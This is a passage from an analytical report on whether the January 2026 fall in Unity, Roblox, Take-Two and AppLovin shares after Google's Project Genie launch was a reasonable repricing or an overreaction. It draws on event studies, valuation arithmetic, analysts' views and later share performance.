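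*Generative AI and Firm Values* (Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, 2024) studied the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It scored companies by how much of their employees' work generative AI could affect. In the two weeks after the release, shares of companies with high scores outperformed those of companies with low scores by 0.44% a day, or about 4.5% in total. Some industries lost value, which is consistent with investors expecting new competitors. The gap built up over the two weeks, so the market again reacted gradually.

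Borri and colleagues studied 29 releases by five leading AI developers between April 2024 and March 2026. Before each release they ranked companies by their sensitivity to AI use, and afterwards they compared the share performance of the top and bottom fifths. From the day of the release to five trading days later, the top fifth outperformed the bottom fifth by 1.7%. After they adjusted for the usual differences between types of share, such as size and recent performance, the gap shrank to 0.9% and was only weakly significant. Prices also began to diverge before the release dates. For 36 releases by other developers, including Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba, the unadjusted gap was about 1%.

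An abnormal return of −22% in one day looks extreme next to these averages, but they cover hundreds of companies and many routine updates, so they would hide a heavy loss at one firm that sold something similar to the new product. Taboga's figures for individual companies are a better comparison. When the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI, a direct rival, fell 35% in two days. MiniMax, another rival, fell 17%. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop AI models but have other large businesses, lost little more than 1%. A release can evidently take a quarter or more off a company's value in a day or two if investors see it as a direct substitute for the company's main product.

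That makes it more plausible that Unity's shares fell in response to Project Genie, though it also raises the question of why investors treated Unity as an engine specialist when most of its revenue comes from advertising. Taboga notes that his figures are plain price changes, not adjusted for the market, and that both of his periods contained other important news. The July period included a fresh escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. He warns that other news could have hidden part of a release's effect as easily as exaggerated it, so the effect could be larger or smaller than the raw fall.

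Gong's study is the closest to January 30 in date and design. He followed 31 companies around the time of Anthropic's announcements in early 2026 about using AI to modernise old business software. Eight earn money by maintaining or replacing such software, sixteen are banks, insurers and payment firms that rely on it, and seven are large technology companies used as the benchmark.

| Event in 2026 | Firms that service old software | Financial firms that use it |
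|---|---|---|
| January 27: Anthropic news about service work | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| February 24: market reaction to its software-modernisation claims | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| March 5: Anthropic report on jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

*Average abnormal returns from the day before each event to the day after, as measured by Gong.*

The February result shows the pattern that the Project Genie explanation requires, since the companies whose business the new tool might take over lost the most. Their extra loss is only borderline statistically significant, and Gong calls the exercise exploratory. His other measurements bear on the delay. If the count starts on February 24, the first group's loss is just 0.9%, so nearly all of the 6.4% loss came on February 23, the day CNBC covered the story. Prices again moved when the coverage appeared, although the coverage and the claims came too close together to separate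 their effects.

None of these studies covers Project Genie. Borri and colleagues include neither it nor the Genie 3 preview among their 29 releases, and none of Gong's 31 companies is a game company. The calculation for Unity, Roblox, Take-Two and AppLovin is a rough version of such a study. A full study would better estimate how much of the fall came from the scare trade by using measured betas and a benchmark of other software companies.

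## The case that the fall was a reasonable repricing

Investors who defended the selling could argue that a share price reflects the profits expected over many years, and that the launch made those profits less certain. This argument did not depend on Project Genie being able to replace a game engine in January 2026.

Martins Vanda, who publishes the investment newsletter martinsvanda, made the fullest case a few days after the launch. He wrote that Wall Street "may be getting this one right", at least about Unity. Vanda sells subscribers ideas for short positions, which pay off when a share falls. He had warned them about Unity in September 2025, so further falls would have helped his reputation. He does not say whether he had bet on them himself.

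XTB had made a shorter version of the argument on the day itself. The broker sells contracts that let customers bet on a price rising or falling, so it benefits from busy trading in either direction. Dolphin Research, which publishes share analysis on the Longport trading app, agreed only in part. In *Gaming Stocks Rout* (2026), it expected Genie to reshape the industry eventually but judged it far from doing so yet.

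### The argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. World models will improve quickly.
2. Cheaper world-building will lower the value of existing tools and increase the supply of games.
3. Share prices reflect profits many years ahead.
4. So a small rise in the chance of disruption justifies a large fall in the price now.

Genie's record supports the claim of quick improvement. The first version, from February 2024, kept a scene consistent for only a few seconds, according to Dolphin Research. Genie 2 followed that December. According to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state*, it ran at 360p and could in theory last a minute, but often went wrong much sooner. Eight months later, Genie 3 reached 720p and several minutes. Since the sell-off, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) have announced, in *Genie 4*, a version that adds sound and better physics.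 But these gains are mostly in how a world looks and sounds and how long it lasts. A game engine's main advantage is in keeping track of rules and hidden facts, and Zhang and colleagues found in October 2026 that video models were still weak at this.

Some premium games take five to seven years and hundreds of millions of dollars to make, and Kachwala reported that Project Genie could reduce both. XTB compared games with text and images, where AI had already made weaker tools irrelevant. Naavik, a games research firm, found that new mobile releases were increasing fastest in categories such as board and puzzle games on iPhones and arcade games on Android, which it thought were probably the easiest for a newcomer to make with AI.

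It is less clear that cheaper worlds make an engine less valuable. If drafting a scene costs less, more people may start games and then need an engine to finish them, which is roughly what Dolphin Research expected. Some evidence points the other way. Konvoy, a venture capital firm, reported that many developers were getting their real productivity gains from outside tools, and few from the AI features that Unity and Epic had added. Konvoy invests in games start-ups, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

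The premise about distant profits is standard finance. A textbook formula values a company at next year's profit divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the yearly return shareholders require and *g* is the yearly growth rate of profits. It makes the simplifying assumptions that both rates stay constant and that shareholders receive all the profit. If *r* is 10% and *g* is 6%, the company is worth 25 times next year's profit, and about 69% of that value comes from profits more than ten years away.

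Unity's share price depended even more heavily on future growth. At Friday's close of $29.10, after the fall, it was still about 82 times the profit expected for the coming year, according to Pillai (2026) in *Unity Software Inc. (U)*, a summary of another investor's case against the shares. Dolphin Research (2026), in *Who Crushed U?*, put Unity's earlier valuation at 40 times EBITDA, a measure of profit before interest, tax and the writing down of assets. It calculated that EBITDA had to more than triple in three years, growing by over 47% a year, to support that valuation. Shares that depend on so much growth can lose a lot of value even if the company keeps all its customers.

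### How large a risk the fall implies

If investors saw no risk of disruption before the launch and nothing else changed, the fall they should accept is:

fall in price = chance of disruption × share of value lost if it happens

Unity's 24% fall equals the expected loss from a 30% chance of losing 80% of its value (0.30 × 80% = 24%), or from a 40% chance of losing 60%. The table shows the chance implied by each company's fall for three sizes of loss.

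| Company | Fall on January 30 | Chance of losing 80% | Chance of losing 60% | Chance of losing 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | 24.2% | 30% | 40% | 61% |
| AppLovin | 16.9% | 21% | 28% | 42% |
| Roblox | 13.2% | 16% | 22% | 33% |
| Take-Two | 7.9% | 10% | 13% | 20% |

Adjusting for the market's fall, with the same beta of 2 as before, lowers the chance of an 80% loss to 28% for Unity and 7.5% for Take-Two.

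These risks are substantial, which is a problem for the argument's conclusion as it is usually put. A share can lose at most all of its value, so if investors previously saw no chance of disruption, they must now see at least a 24% chance of it to justify a 24% fall. The required increase is still large if they already saw some risk. For example, if investors saw a 10% chance of an 80% loss, that chance would have to rise to about 38% to take another 24% off the price.

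The fall is easier to justify if the launch lowered expected growth. In the textbook example, cutting *g* from 6% to 4.7% reduces the company's value from 25 times next year's profit to about 19 times, a fall of 24%. An investor might reasonably change a forecast of long-run growth by 1.3 percentage points after seeing a new competitor. This assumption is much less extreme than a 30% chance of near-ruin, though the investor has to apply the lower rate for ever.

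The shares' later performance also can't settle whether the odds were right. Unity traded at $47.48 on November 24, according to TradeDirect's *Unity Software Rg* (2026), well above its price before the launch. But even an investor who saw a 30% chance of disaster in January would have thought Unity more likely to escape it.

### Unity

Vanda thought Unity was more exposed than the other companies because it had little room left to grow. The makers of 82 of the top 100 mobile games already subscribed to its tools, so it had turned to raising prices. He attributed most of its recent revenue growth to those increases. Then Google offered a tool that might let developers bypass part of what Unity sells. Companies in that position usually cut prices to keep their customers, which would undo the growth. On this argument, Project Genie could hurt Unity just by making the next price increase harder,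 even if it didn't replace Unity.

Customers do seem to have resented the increases. Konvoy (2026) reported in March that more studios were planning to leave Unity after it raised the price of its enterprise licence by 25%. However, the alternatives gaining popularity were Godot and Defold, both free, conventional game engines. This supports Vanda's point about pricing but suggests that world models were not yet the main threat.

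He also expected Unity's smallest mobile developers to leave first, since their budgets are tiny and their games are simple. This argument is weaker because most of them pay Unity nothing. Bank of America estimated that 70% of mobile games run on Unity but only about 10% of developers pay for it, according to the financial news service TheFly. Dolphin Research pointed out that even Unity's professional plan, at $210 a month, cost less than the standard price of the Google subscription that included Project Genie.

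The biggest objection is that Unity earns about two-thirds of its revenue from advertising. Vanda answered that fewer games built with Unity would mean fewer places for it to sell ads. But Unity's advertising products also work in apps built with other software, so a developer could stop using the engine and still run ads through Unity.

Dolphin Research valued Unity's advertising business at $10 billion, which left $2.5 billion of the company's value at Friday's close for the engine and its tools. That was four times their expected 2026 sales, compared with a more normal eight. By the same method, the engine and tools were worth about $6.4 billion at Thursday's price, or roughly ten times sales. If investors did not change their valuation of the advertising business, they cut the engine's value by about 60% in a day.

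It also limits what the engine could cost shareholders. At $6.4 billion, the engine made up 39% of Unity's value on Thursday. It would take a 62% chance of losing the whole engine business, with no harm to advertising, to justify Friday's fall. Unity would lose 60% of its value only if the engine became worthless and the advertising business also lost a third of its value. For an 80% loss, advertising would have to lose two-thirds. So the 30% and 40% chances in the table are for outcomes that include harm to advertising as well as to the engine.

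More games could even help that business. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, argued that a flood of AI-made games would make prominent ad placement more important (Kumaresan, 2026, *Is Unity Stock Attractive After The Recent Selloff In Gaming Shares?*). His reasoning is partly sound. Players have limited time, so more games would compete for roughly the same attention, and their makers might have to pay more to be noticed. But makers can't sensibly pay more for a new player than they expect to earn from that player, and someone who moves between thousands of nearly free games may not bring in much. Thill's argument therefore holds only if many of the new games make money.

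Some fall is easier to defend for Unity than for the other companies, partly because its shares were so expensive beforehand. Dolphin Research thought the price was too low by February 12, when Unity was worth less than $9 billion. But Dolphin's conservative valuation was about $11 billion, which was still below Unity's $12.5 billion market value at the close on January 30.

### Roblox

XTB called Project Genie direct competition for Roblox's core business, since both let ordinary users make worlds. Dolphin Research identified two ways this could reduce Roblox's profits. A surge of simple games made elsewhere could draw players away, and creators who no longer needed Roblox Studio might refuse to give Roblox such a large share of their earnings.

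Dolphin Research estimates that Roblox keeps about 22% of that money after creator incentives and the difference between the prices at which it sells and buys back its currency. If competition pushed that percentage down to 19%, Roblox's income from the money would drop by about 14%, close to the 13.2% fall in its shares. Profits would drop further unless costs fell too. A decline from 22% to 19% is a much milder assumption than a 16% chance of Roblox losing four-fifths of its value.

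However, creators pay for access to players as well as for tools. Dolphin Research counted 130 million daily users on Roblox, and a creator who builds a world in Project Genie reaches none of them. Creators can also use AI without leaving Roblox. In October 2026, more than 80% of its 100 most-played games used AI to speed up development, according to Takahashi (2026), in *Roblox says more than 80% of its top 100 games used AI*.

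Running costs are a further obstacle. A conventional game runs mostly on the player's own device, while a world model needs a data centre to generate every second of play. Dolphin Research calculated that the $250 monthly subscription bought 400 to 600 one-minute sessions, which comes to about 40 to 60 cents a minute, or $25 to $38 an hour. The subscription price is not Google's actual cost, and AI models tend to get cheaper to run, but the cost would have to fall enormously before generated worlds could compete with Roblox's mostly free games.

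### Take-Two

The repricing argument is weakest for Take-Two, and Vanda hardly tried to make it. He compared games like *Grand Theft Auto* to Hollywood blockbusters and thought a small team using AI could not match them for quite a long time. XTB also considered the big franchises safer, but mistakenly suggested that Take-Two might lose relevance in development tools, which it does not sell.

A 7.9% fall fits a 10% chance of Take-Two losing 80% of its value, or a 13% chance of it losing 60%. The first would mean a one-in-ten chance that generated worlds destroy most of the combined value of *Grand Theft Auto*, *NBA 2K* and Zynga's mobile games. A threat to the mobile games alone is more plausible. They bring in roughly half of revenue, and Vanda expected AI to affect games of that kind early. If they also made up half of Take-Two's value, a 16% chance of losing them entirely would account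 for the fall. They probably made up less, given how much investors expected from *Grand Theft Auto VI*. If they made up a quarter, the chance would have to be 32%.

Cheaper development would also save Take-Two money. Quinn argued that AI could remove the costs and bottlenecks that had repeatedly delayed *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Those who expect disruption can reply that enormous budgets protect Take-Two because few rivals can afford to make similar games, and that lower costs would let more of them try. But the new game's appeal does not depend on its budget alone. *GTA VI’s launch causes 26% drop in live-service game attention* (Smith, 2026) reports that the game took 31.4% of all measured gaming attention in its launch week that November.

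### AppLovin

AppLovin had no game engine or games, so the case for marking down its shares depends on advertising. Dolphin Research suggested that Google could use Genie to generate interactive ads and draw game makers' advertising budgets into its own network. It also thought a wave of cheap games might lower the value of the ad space AppLovin already sells, the opposite of Thill's prediction. For the 16.9% fall to be reasonable on these grounds alone, investors had to see a 21% chance of AppLovin losing 80% of its value, or a 28% chance of it losing 60%. An app that makes one-minute worlds and sells no advertising is weak evidence for odds that high.

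Dolphin Research had a better explanation for the fall in AppLovin's shares, which was competition from Meta. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had largely stopped buying ad space in other companies' iPhone apps after Apple restricted tracking in 2021, and AppLovin came to dominate that market. In late January 2026, surveys of app publishers by the data firm TickerTrends indicated that Meta had returned and was bidding aggressively enough to raise publishers' revenue from Meta three to five times. A rival with Meta's money and data directly threatens AppLovin's main business.

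Some of AppLovin's fall may therefore have been a reasonable repricing that had little to do with Project Genie. Unity competes in the same market, so Meta's return could also explain part of Unity's fall. If so, the cut to the engine's value would be smaller than 60%.

### Which analysts cut their ratings or targets

Few analysts acted on the disruption argument. The clearest case is UBS, which lowered its price target for Unity to $32, the price it expected the shares to reach. The bank cited competition from Meta and Project Genie, according to StocksToTrade (2026), a website that sells trading software and is not a strong source. Benchmark, a brokerage, kept its neutral "Hold" rating and warned of disruption by AI, according to Trefis' *U Stock Falls -33% With A 5-day Losing Spree* (2026).

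Both websites also link the slide in Unity's shares to Bank of America's decision to cut its price target to $18. The bank made that cut on January 26, three days before the launch, because it considered Unity too expensive compared with other advertising companies, according to *BofA Lowers Unity Software (U) PT to $18 Citing Premium Valuation* (Fatima, 2026).

A larger round of cuts followed on February 12, when nine firms lowered their targets for Unity. TIKR's *Unity Software* reports that Piper Sandler cut its target from $59 to $29 and UBS from $32 to $26. But Unity had published a disappointing revenue forecast the day before, so the cuts are weak evidence of how analysts viewed Project Genie. Wedbush did cite AI, along with the forecast and a change in Unity's strategy, when it lowered its target from $37 to $30, but it kept its "Outperform" rating. Tripon (2026), not Wedbush, drew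 the connection to Project Genie, in *Wedbush Cuts Target Price on Unity (U) to $30*. Barchart reported that Oppenheimer had upgraded Unity on February 10 and called the fear of world models "fundamentally misplaced".

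## The case that investors misread the tool

Most of the analysts, executives and developers who commented on the fall agreed with Oppenheimer that investors had made a mistake, but gave different reasons. Some said that what the app produced wasn't a game. Others thought the technology lacked something that commercial games depend on, or that game companies earn their money from audiences and famous titles, which a model cannot generate. Their arguments are generally a much stronger defense of Take-Two than of Unity, which lost three times as large a share of its value.

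### Project Genie does not make games

Sherwood News reported that Piotr Poniatowski, an analyst at the Polish bank mBank, called Project Genie a "one-minute-long walking simulator generator". A walking simulator is a game in which the player does little except explore. Poniatowski said users could not crouch, climb, dodge or shoot. He seems to have been wrong about climbing, since Google's controls include a key for it, but walking, jumping and climbing for a minute still gives a player very little to do.

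The games press took much the same view. Kotaku (2026) wrote that the app's creations "aren't games at all" and mentioned a demonstration in which a race track changed while someone drove on it. An investor at a venture capital firm spent part of a weekend with the app and described the results in Founder Collective's *Gaming Stocks Tanked After Project Genie*. The worlds, which included a magic school with animal students and a laser-tag battle between scarabs, degraded quickly and were awkward to control. The app also could not support the progression and layered rules that keep people playing a game for months.

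Take-Two's executives made the point to shareholders on the company's quarterly results call on February 3. Andrew Marok, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said investors had been asking him how world models differ from game engines, and asked what tools like Genie could and could not do. Karl Slatoff, Take-Two's president, replied that "Genie is not a game engine", according to The Motley Fool's *Take-Two (TTWO) Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He said it looked more like "procedurally generated interactive video", or video that software generates as the viewer moves. He added that building a world is a very small part of Take-Two's work, which also involves a story, a mission structure and an emotional connection with the player.

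This describes the January app accurately, but it does not show that the sellers were wrong, because their case rested on profits far in the future. Founder Collective called the fall an overreaction but also saw the app as a signal of what was coming. It recalled how quickly AI video had improved since a garbled early clip of Will Smith eating pasta, and expected similar leaps from world models.

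Andrew Green, chief executive of Storygrounds, agreed that the technology was heading somewhere important and disputed only the timing. "The timeline is not what traders think it is," he said, according to PocketGamer.biz. He compared the investors who sold to someone who finds coal in 1000 BC and sees the industrial revolution coming.

A long delay before the threat arrives helps the critics' case less than one might expect. In the textbook example of a company worth 25 times next year's profit, about 48% of the value comes from profits more than twenty years away. A threat that was certain to wipe out those profits, and no earlier ones, would justify a bigger fall than any company suffered on January 30. So the critics need to show that the threat is improbable as well as distant, and a prototype's limits are weak evidence of that.

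The fall on Friday was justified only if the launch made game companies' prospects look worse than they had on Wednesday. But the app could do less than the version Google had shown in August, and the news was mostly that more people could use it.

### Commercial games need a reliable record

Matthew Bromberg, Unity's chief executive, wrote in a statement quoted by Video Games Chronicle that world models are unsuitable on their own for games that need "consistent, repeatable player experiences", because their outputs are probabilistic. Developers could edit a generated world mainly by rewording the prompt, which is too imprecise for setting, say, how much damage a sword does.

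Marok made a similar argument when he upgraded Take-Two later in February. He wrote that investors had jumped from the fact that world models can generate environments to the conclusion that engines are obsolete, which "skips the hard part". He called the reasons that finished games behave deterministically "structural, not cosmetic".

The requirement is easiest to see in multiplayer games. When one player shoots at another in a typical online shooter, both players' devices send their inputs to a server, which stores both characters' positions, applies the rules once and sends each player the result. Both screens therefore show the same event from different views. A world model that generated each player's view separately could show a hit on one screen and a miss on the other, with nothing to determine which was correct.

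David Baszucki, Roblox's chief executive, told investors on February 5 that the company was introducing "native server authority", which gives the server final authority over what happens in a game. He called it very necessary for competitive games, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Roblox Q4 and Full Year 2025 Financial Results Transcript* (2026). On the same call he distinguished Roblox's synchronised 3D worlds from systems "operating in video latent space", the compressed form in which many AI models process images.

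Saved progress raises a similar difficulty. An engine can reload a player's level, money and possessions a year later. Genie 3's one-minute memory holds about 1,440 pictures, and perhaps none of them shows what is in the player's bag. Tim Sweeney, who runs Epic Games, wrote that world models lack memory and store what they do retain in "an inefficient and expensive format", mobilegamer.biz reported.

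In-game payments depend on both. A player who buys a basketball shirt for a character expects to own the same shirt tomorrow and wants other players to see it. The player's balance also has to drop by exactly the price. In the last three months of 2025, purchases of virtual currency, extra content and the like made up 76% of Take-Two's net bookings, a measure of sales, or about $1.3 billion. A game that couldn't keep reliable records of purchases would struggle to make these sales.

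These cases all need a record of random outcomes that every player's device and every later session can consult. Calling them "deterministic" is slightly misleading, since conventional games use chance too. The distinction affects whether the limit is permanent, because chance is part of how world models work, whereas engineers can add a missing record. Zhang and colleagues added one in their October tests and greatly improved the results, though only for short clips and not for a game with thousands of players.

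Few of the critics claimed the limit would last. Slatoff stressed that Genie was at an early stage. Jonathan Lai, a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote only that world models would not build traditional big-budget games "anytime soon". Bromberg said on February 11 that the one-minute limit would probably improve, according to StatementDog's *Unity Software Inc (U) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Unity's results call.

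Sweeney expected engines and world models to keep overtaking each other until they merged. World models would contribute a vast, loosely organised knowledge of how things look and sound, and engines would contribute consistent data and simulation. That seems the most likely outcome on the evidence so far. Games would still need the work an engine does, but Unity might not be the company paid to do it.

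Bromberg's answer, probably the best argument anyone made for Unity, was that the company had never sold the part of a game that world models make. "The Unity engine is not an asset generator," he told investors, according to Benzinga's *Unity Software Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Artists have always made most of a game's characters and scenery in other programs and brought them into Unity, which adds the physics, rules, networking and payments. On this view, a world model competes with drawing and modelling software, and Unity gains from having more material to assemble.

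This argument has a gap. On the call, Bromberg spoke of turning world models' output into 3D assets inside Unity, but Project Genie produces video. An engine can't use the objects in that video until somebody works out their shapes and positions. Bromberg said Unity's AI agents could already build high-quality scenes from video, but he gave no figures for how well they did it or how much repair the scenes needed.

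Unity also provides rendering, lighting and basic physics. After going through the stages of making a game, Dolphin Research concluded that Genie could in principle take over some of this work, while Unity would still handle the precise rules and make one game run on many kinds of phone and computer. It thought Genie could already replace part of what Unity does for simple single-player games. These games don't have to keep different players' screens consistent, and many need to remember very little. The determinism argument is therefore weakest for small, simple games, which are a large part of what people make with Unity, and strongest for games like *Grand Theft Auto Online*.

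### Players come for other players and familiar games

Robert Coolbrith of the investment bank Evercore ISI thought the day's share prices "largely discount the importance of" creativity and of "social/network effects in open world gaming". A network effect exists when a product becomes more useful to each person as more people use it, as when a player's friends join an online game. Dylan Becker of William Blair, another investment bank, called investors' concerns "overblown". At most a sentence from each analyst was made public, with little of the reasoning behind it.

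Part of the case rests on Roblox's figures. The platform peaked at 45 million simultaneous users in August 2025, and the following month a single game, *Steal a Brainrot*, reached 25.4 million simultaneous players. Creators earned more than $1.5 billion from Roblox over the year. They have good reason to stay where that audience is, and a player who leaves has to persuade friends to come too.

Take-Two's equivalent is its franchises. It released *Grand Theft Auto V* in 2013 and has sold more than 225 million copies. In the last quarter of 2025, players' spending inside the game's online version and the rest of the series still grew by 27%. Marok thought the value of such a company lay more in its ability to "ship this game to massive audiences" than in its ability to create a game. Joost van Dreunen, the New York University lecturer who charted the fall, told Sherwood News that lasting value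 comes from a company's own engine, from running games as continuing services and from player communities, all of which take years to build.

Poniatowski called the fall an "unjustified overreaction" and expected the makers of the biggest games to benefit most from tools like Genie, according to ChannelNews' *AI Hype Hits Gaming Stocks, But Experts Say Risk Overstated*. Their costs would drop, and they would still own their stories and characters. He worried more about small studios, which would face more competition from people working alone. Alicia Reese, an analyst at Wedbush, expected studios to adopt the technology for prototyping, testing and making artwork, according to PYMNTS's *Analysts Downplay Google AI Threat to Video Gaming*.

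Roblox's network of players is a good defence against a rival that has none, but those players can switch games very quickly. Naveen Chopra, Roblox's finance chief, told investors that two of the year's largest hits, *Steal a Brainrot* and *Grow a Garden*, had not launched when the company made its forecast for 2025. Within months they were drawing record crowds. Dolphin Research warned that Roblox's simple games tend to have short lives and that many of its developers are weak at keeping them going, so activity can fall quickly when the games falter. If the next hit appeared on another platform, groups of friends might well follow it there.

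Eric Kress, principal of Gossamer Consulting Group, was roughly right to think that AI-made games could "possibly" disrupt platforms built on user-generated content, such as Roblox, but would "absolutely not" replace *Grand Theft Auto* or *Call of Duty*. He also doubted that Google would be the company to disrupt those platforms, given its record of abandoning game projects such as the streaming service Stadia. That is a fair reason to discount Google's chances, but a competitor could release a similar model, and Roblox shareholders would lose just as much.

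Unity benefits least from network effects, because players do not choose a game for the engine it runs on. Its nearest equivalent is the dependence of developers who have already built games on Unity, since moving a live game to another engine is slow and risky. That dependence protects income from existing games for some years, but it gives developers starting from scratch no reason to choose Unity. Coolbrith and Becker were defending game shares in general, but the argument from networks and franchises best fits the companies whose shares fell least.

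### Games are not in short supply

Van Dreunen's main argument in his essay on the sell-off was economic. He pointed out that mobile app stores and Steam, the largest shop for computer games, are already cluttered. A tool that makes worlds cheaply adds to this oversupply without adding players, time to play or money to spend. Drawing on an article by the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, he argued that AI companies had greatly increased the supply of such products without showing who would pay for them.

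He used Ubisoft as his example. The company employs 17,000 people, has well-known series and has specialised for years in large, detailed worlds, yet it was struggling. If worlds were what players lacked, Ubisoft should have been thriving.

Strauss Zelnick, Take-Two's chief executive, made a similar case in March, arguing that cheap tools have let people produce thousands of games a year for years, yet nearly all the hits come from large companies and a few well-funded independents. He called the idea of producing a hit at the push of a button "laughable", according to Video Games Chronicle's *Take-Two CEO says it’s ‘laughable’ to say AI like Google Project Genie*. He compared AI-made games to AI-made songs, which sound professional but which he thought nobody wants to hear twice.

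Roblox is a useful test of this because anyone can already make a game there without paying for tools. Its top 1,000 creators earned $1.3 billion in 2025, an average of $1.3 million each and more than four-fifths of everything Roblox paid creators. Free tools evidently did not spread the rewards very widely. But Roblox also counts against the second half of Zelnick's claim, since its biggest hits of 2025 came from outside creators and surprised the company. Even if rewards stay concentrated, shareholders in established publishers have to worry that the rewards will go to different people.

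The evidence on whether players will accept AI-made games is mixed. Van Dreunen cites *inZOI*, a rival to *The Sims*, which sold well until players tired of its obviously AI-generated objects and characters. Sherwood News reports that in December 2025 the publisher Running With Scissors cancelled a planned game after people objected to AI-generated graphics in its trailer, and the Indie Game Awards withdrew its top prize from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* after learning that the game had launched with some AI-generated textures.

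The last case arguably points the other way. The judges had chosen the game as the best of the year with the textures in it, and changed their decision when they learned where the textures came from. GamesRadar+ also reported that Steam games that openly use generative AI, including *Call of Duty: Black Ops 6*, had earned $660 million. People presumably bought *Call of Duty* for other reasons, so the figure is weak evidence of demand for a world that a model generates from start to finish. It does suggest that many players will tolerate some AI in a game they already want. Players seem most hostile when AI work is noticeable and looks bad, and better models would reduce that problem.

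Such games could also be expensive to run. Van Dreunen quotes the AI researcher Julian Togelius, who noted that when a game's characters talk through a commercial chatbot, every conversation costs several cents. Dolphin Research applied the same reasoning to Genie, since the cost of running a generated game would keep growing as long as people played it.

Roblox's accounts give an idea of the scale of the problem. In the last quarter of 2025 its users spent 35 billion hours on the platform, and it took in $2.2 billion in bookings:

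$2.2 billion ÷ 35 billion hours ≈ $0.06 an hour

Dolphin Research's session estimate implies that Google subscribers pay $25 to $38 an hour for a generated world, roughly 400 to 600 times what Roblox collects per hour of play. The comparison is rough because the subscription price is not Google's cost. Even so, a gap that large would make it unviable to run a free game on the January version of the technology.

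One objection is that AI gets cheaper. If the cost fell tenfold every year, which would be very fast, it would reach Roblox's six cents in a little under three years. Van Dreunen expected this objection and rejected it because of what people enjoy. He argued that they like making choices only in the fun parts. They get tired of choosing a film on a streaming service, and they never took to designing their own trainers online. In his view, they want professionals to make them something marvellous.

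He may be right about most players, but his argument addresses only the prediction that everyone will generate private games at home. Cheap generation could still let a few thousand talented people make games for everybody else, as already happens on Roblox. Weak demand is also a problem for Bromberg's optimism. Bromberg, like Thill, expected a flood of new games to help Unity's advertising business, and van Dreunen thought a glut should favour AppLovin. Both expectations depend on the extra games making money, which van Dreunen's argument about demand gives reason to doubt.

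### What the critics had at stake

Executives had an obvious interest in calming shareholders. Bromberg posted his statement on the day Unity lost a quarter of its value. Zelnick's first chance to respond in public was a results call, where the first question, from Doug Creutz of the investment bank TD Cowen, was about the fall. Zelnick said he was "a little confused" by it, given that Take-Two had hundreds of AI trials under way. He called Google's release "an opportunity, not a problem" in *Take-Two CEO*, an interview with The Game Business from the same week. Yet he has also said that generative AI has "zero part" in what Rockstar is building, as GamesRadar+ noted. Both statements can be true, since a promising tool may still go unused on one project, but they mean that the game investors cared about most had not benefited from the gains he described.

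Baszucki, like any chief executive in the industry, was unlikely to tell investors that the sellers had a point. He called world models "interesting" and said Roblox had developed its own, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *Roblox hypes AI content generation and older player potential after strong financials*.

Their claims about the app are easy to check and mostly agree with the limits Google published. Their forecasts deserve more suspicion. Outsiders such as Green and Kress had less riding on a particular share price, though they too make their living from the games business. Yoni Dayan, a production director at Ubisoft, said the episode measured investors' "financial literacy on AI capabilities" more than any real risk to the industry. That view was popular among developers, who know how games are made but have no special knowledge of how to value shares.

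Many analysts had already recommended Take-Two's shares before the launch. MarketBeat's *Take-Two Interactive Software (NASDAQ:TTWO) Raised to "Strong-Buy" at Raymond James Financial* counted nineteen analysts who recommended buying the shares and one who recommended selling them. UBS had raised its price target to $300 on January 28, the day before Google opened Project Genie. An analyst who has just told clients to buy finds it easier to call a fall an overreaction than to withdraw the advice. Kumaresan reported that Thill also kept his existing "Buy" rating on Unity. Opinion on that company was more divided, and Bank of America had set a target of $18 before the launch.

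Marok's upgrade shows little more than that his estimate of Take-Two's value had not fallen as far as its share price, although a changed rating looks like stronger evidence. Raymond James already rated Take-Two "outperform", and by the time he raised it to "strong buy", with a target of $285, the shares had dropped to about $205, some 14% below their price before the fall. A lower price alone can turn a good rating into a better one.

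## Whether later results and products bore out the fear

Investors who sold on January 30 expected tools like Genie to do lasting damage to companies that sell game engines or run platforms for user-made games. If they were right, Unity should eventually lose small customers and find it harder to raise prices, and Roblox should lose players and creators. Critics of the sell-off expected that the shares would recover once investors understood the app, that games would still need engines, and that the biggest titles would keep their audiences.

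By late November 2026, Unity's shares were well above their price before the fall and Roblox's were well below theirs, so neither forecast fits every company. The sellers' argument was also mostly about profits many years away, and only early signs of damage could appear within ten months.

### The shares after January 30

Any recovery in the shares on Monday, February 2, was brief. Within days, Unity's shares were down more than 35% since the launch, according to Martins Vanda, and they fell again after the company issued a disappointing revenue forecast on February 11. The next day Unity was worth less than $9 billion, or less than about $21 a share, about 45% below its price on the evening of January 29.

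| Company | January 29 | February | October 7 (early) | Late November | Change from January 29 to latest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unity | $38.40 | under about $21 | $46.57 | $47.48 | +24% |
| Roblox | $75.73 | – | $43.87 | $51.65 | −32% |
| Take-Two | $239.27 | about $205 | $201.90 | – | −16% |

Roblox shares were even lower in the summer. In August, TSOH Investment Research's *Roblox* (2026) put the company's value at about $24 billion, which works out to roughly $34 a share, less than half the January price. The November figure in the table, from Earnings Feed's *RBLX*, includes a 10.6% rise on November 23.

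The next table gives the main reason that the press or the company's own announcements suggest for each large move.

| Date | Move | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| February 11–12 | Unity fell to under about $21 | Disappointing revenue forecast |
| October 7 | Unity up about 4%, Roblox down about 4% | Partnership between Google and Unity |
| October 29 | Roblox down as much as 19% after hours | Lower bookings and a weak forecast |
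| November 5 | Unity up 22.8% | Third-quarter results |
| November 20 | Take-Two rose in a falling market | First sales figures for *Grand Theft Auto VI* |

Project Genie is not the main reason for any of these moves, although Google announced a better version, Genie 4, on October 27 and opened it to subscribers on November 18. InTickers' *Unity Software Inc. (U) Stock Analysis* gives a price of $51.49 in a report dated November 8, so Unity's shares fell about 8% between then and November 24, a period that also included a sharp fall in the wider market. If there had been another crash like January's, the shares would have had to recover almost at once for the net loss to be this small.

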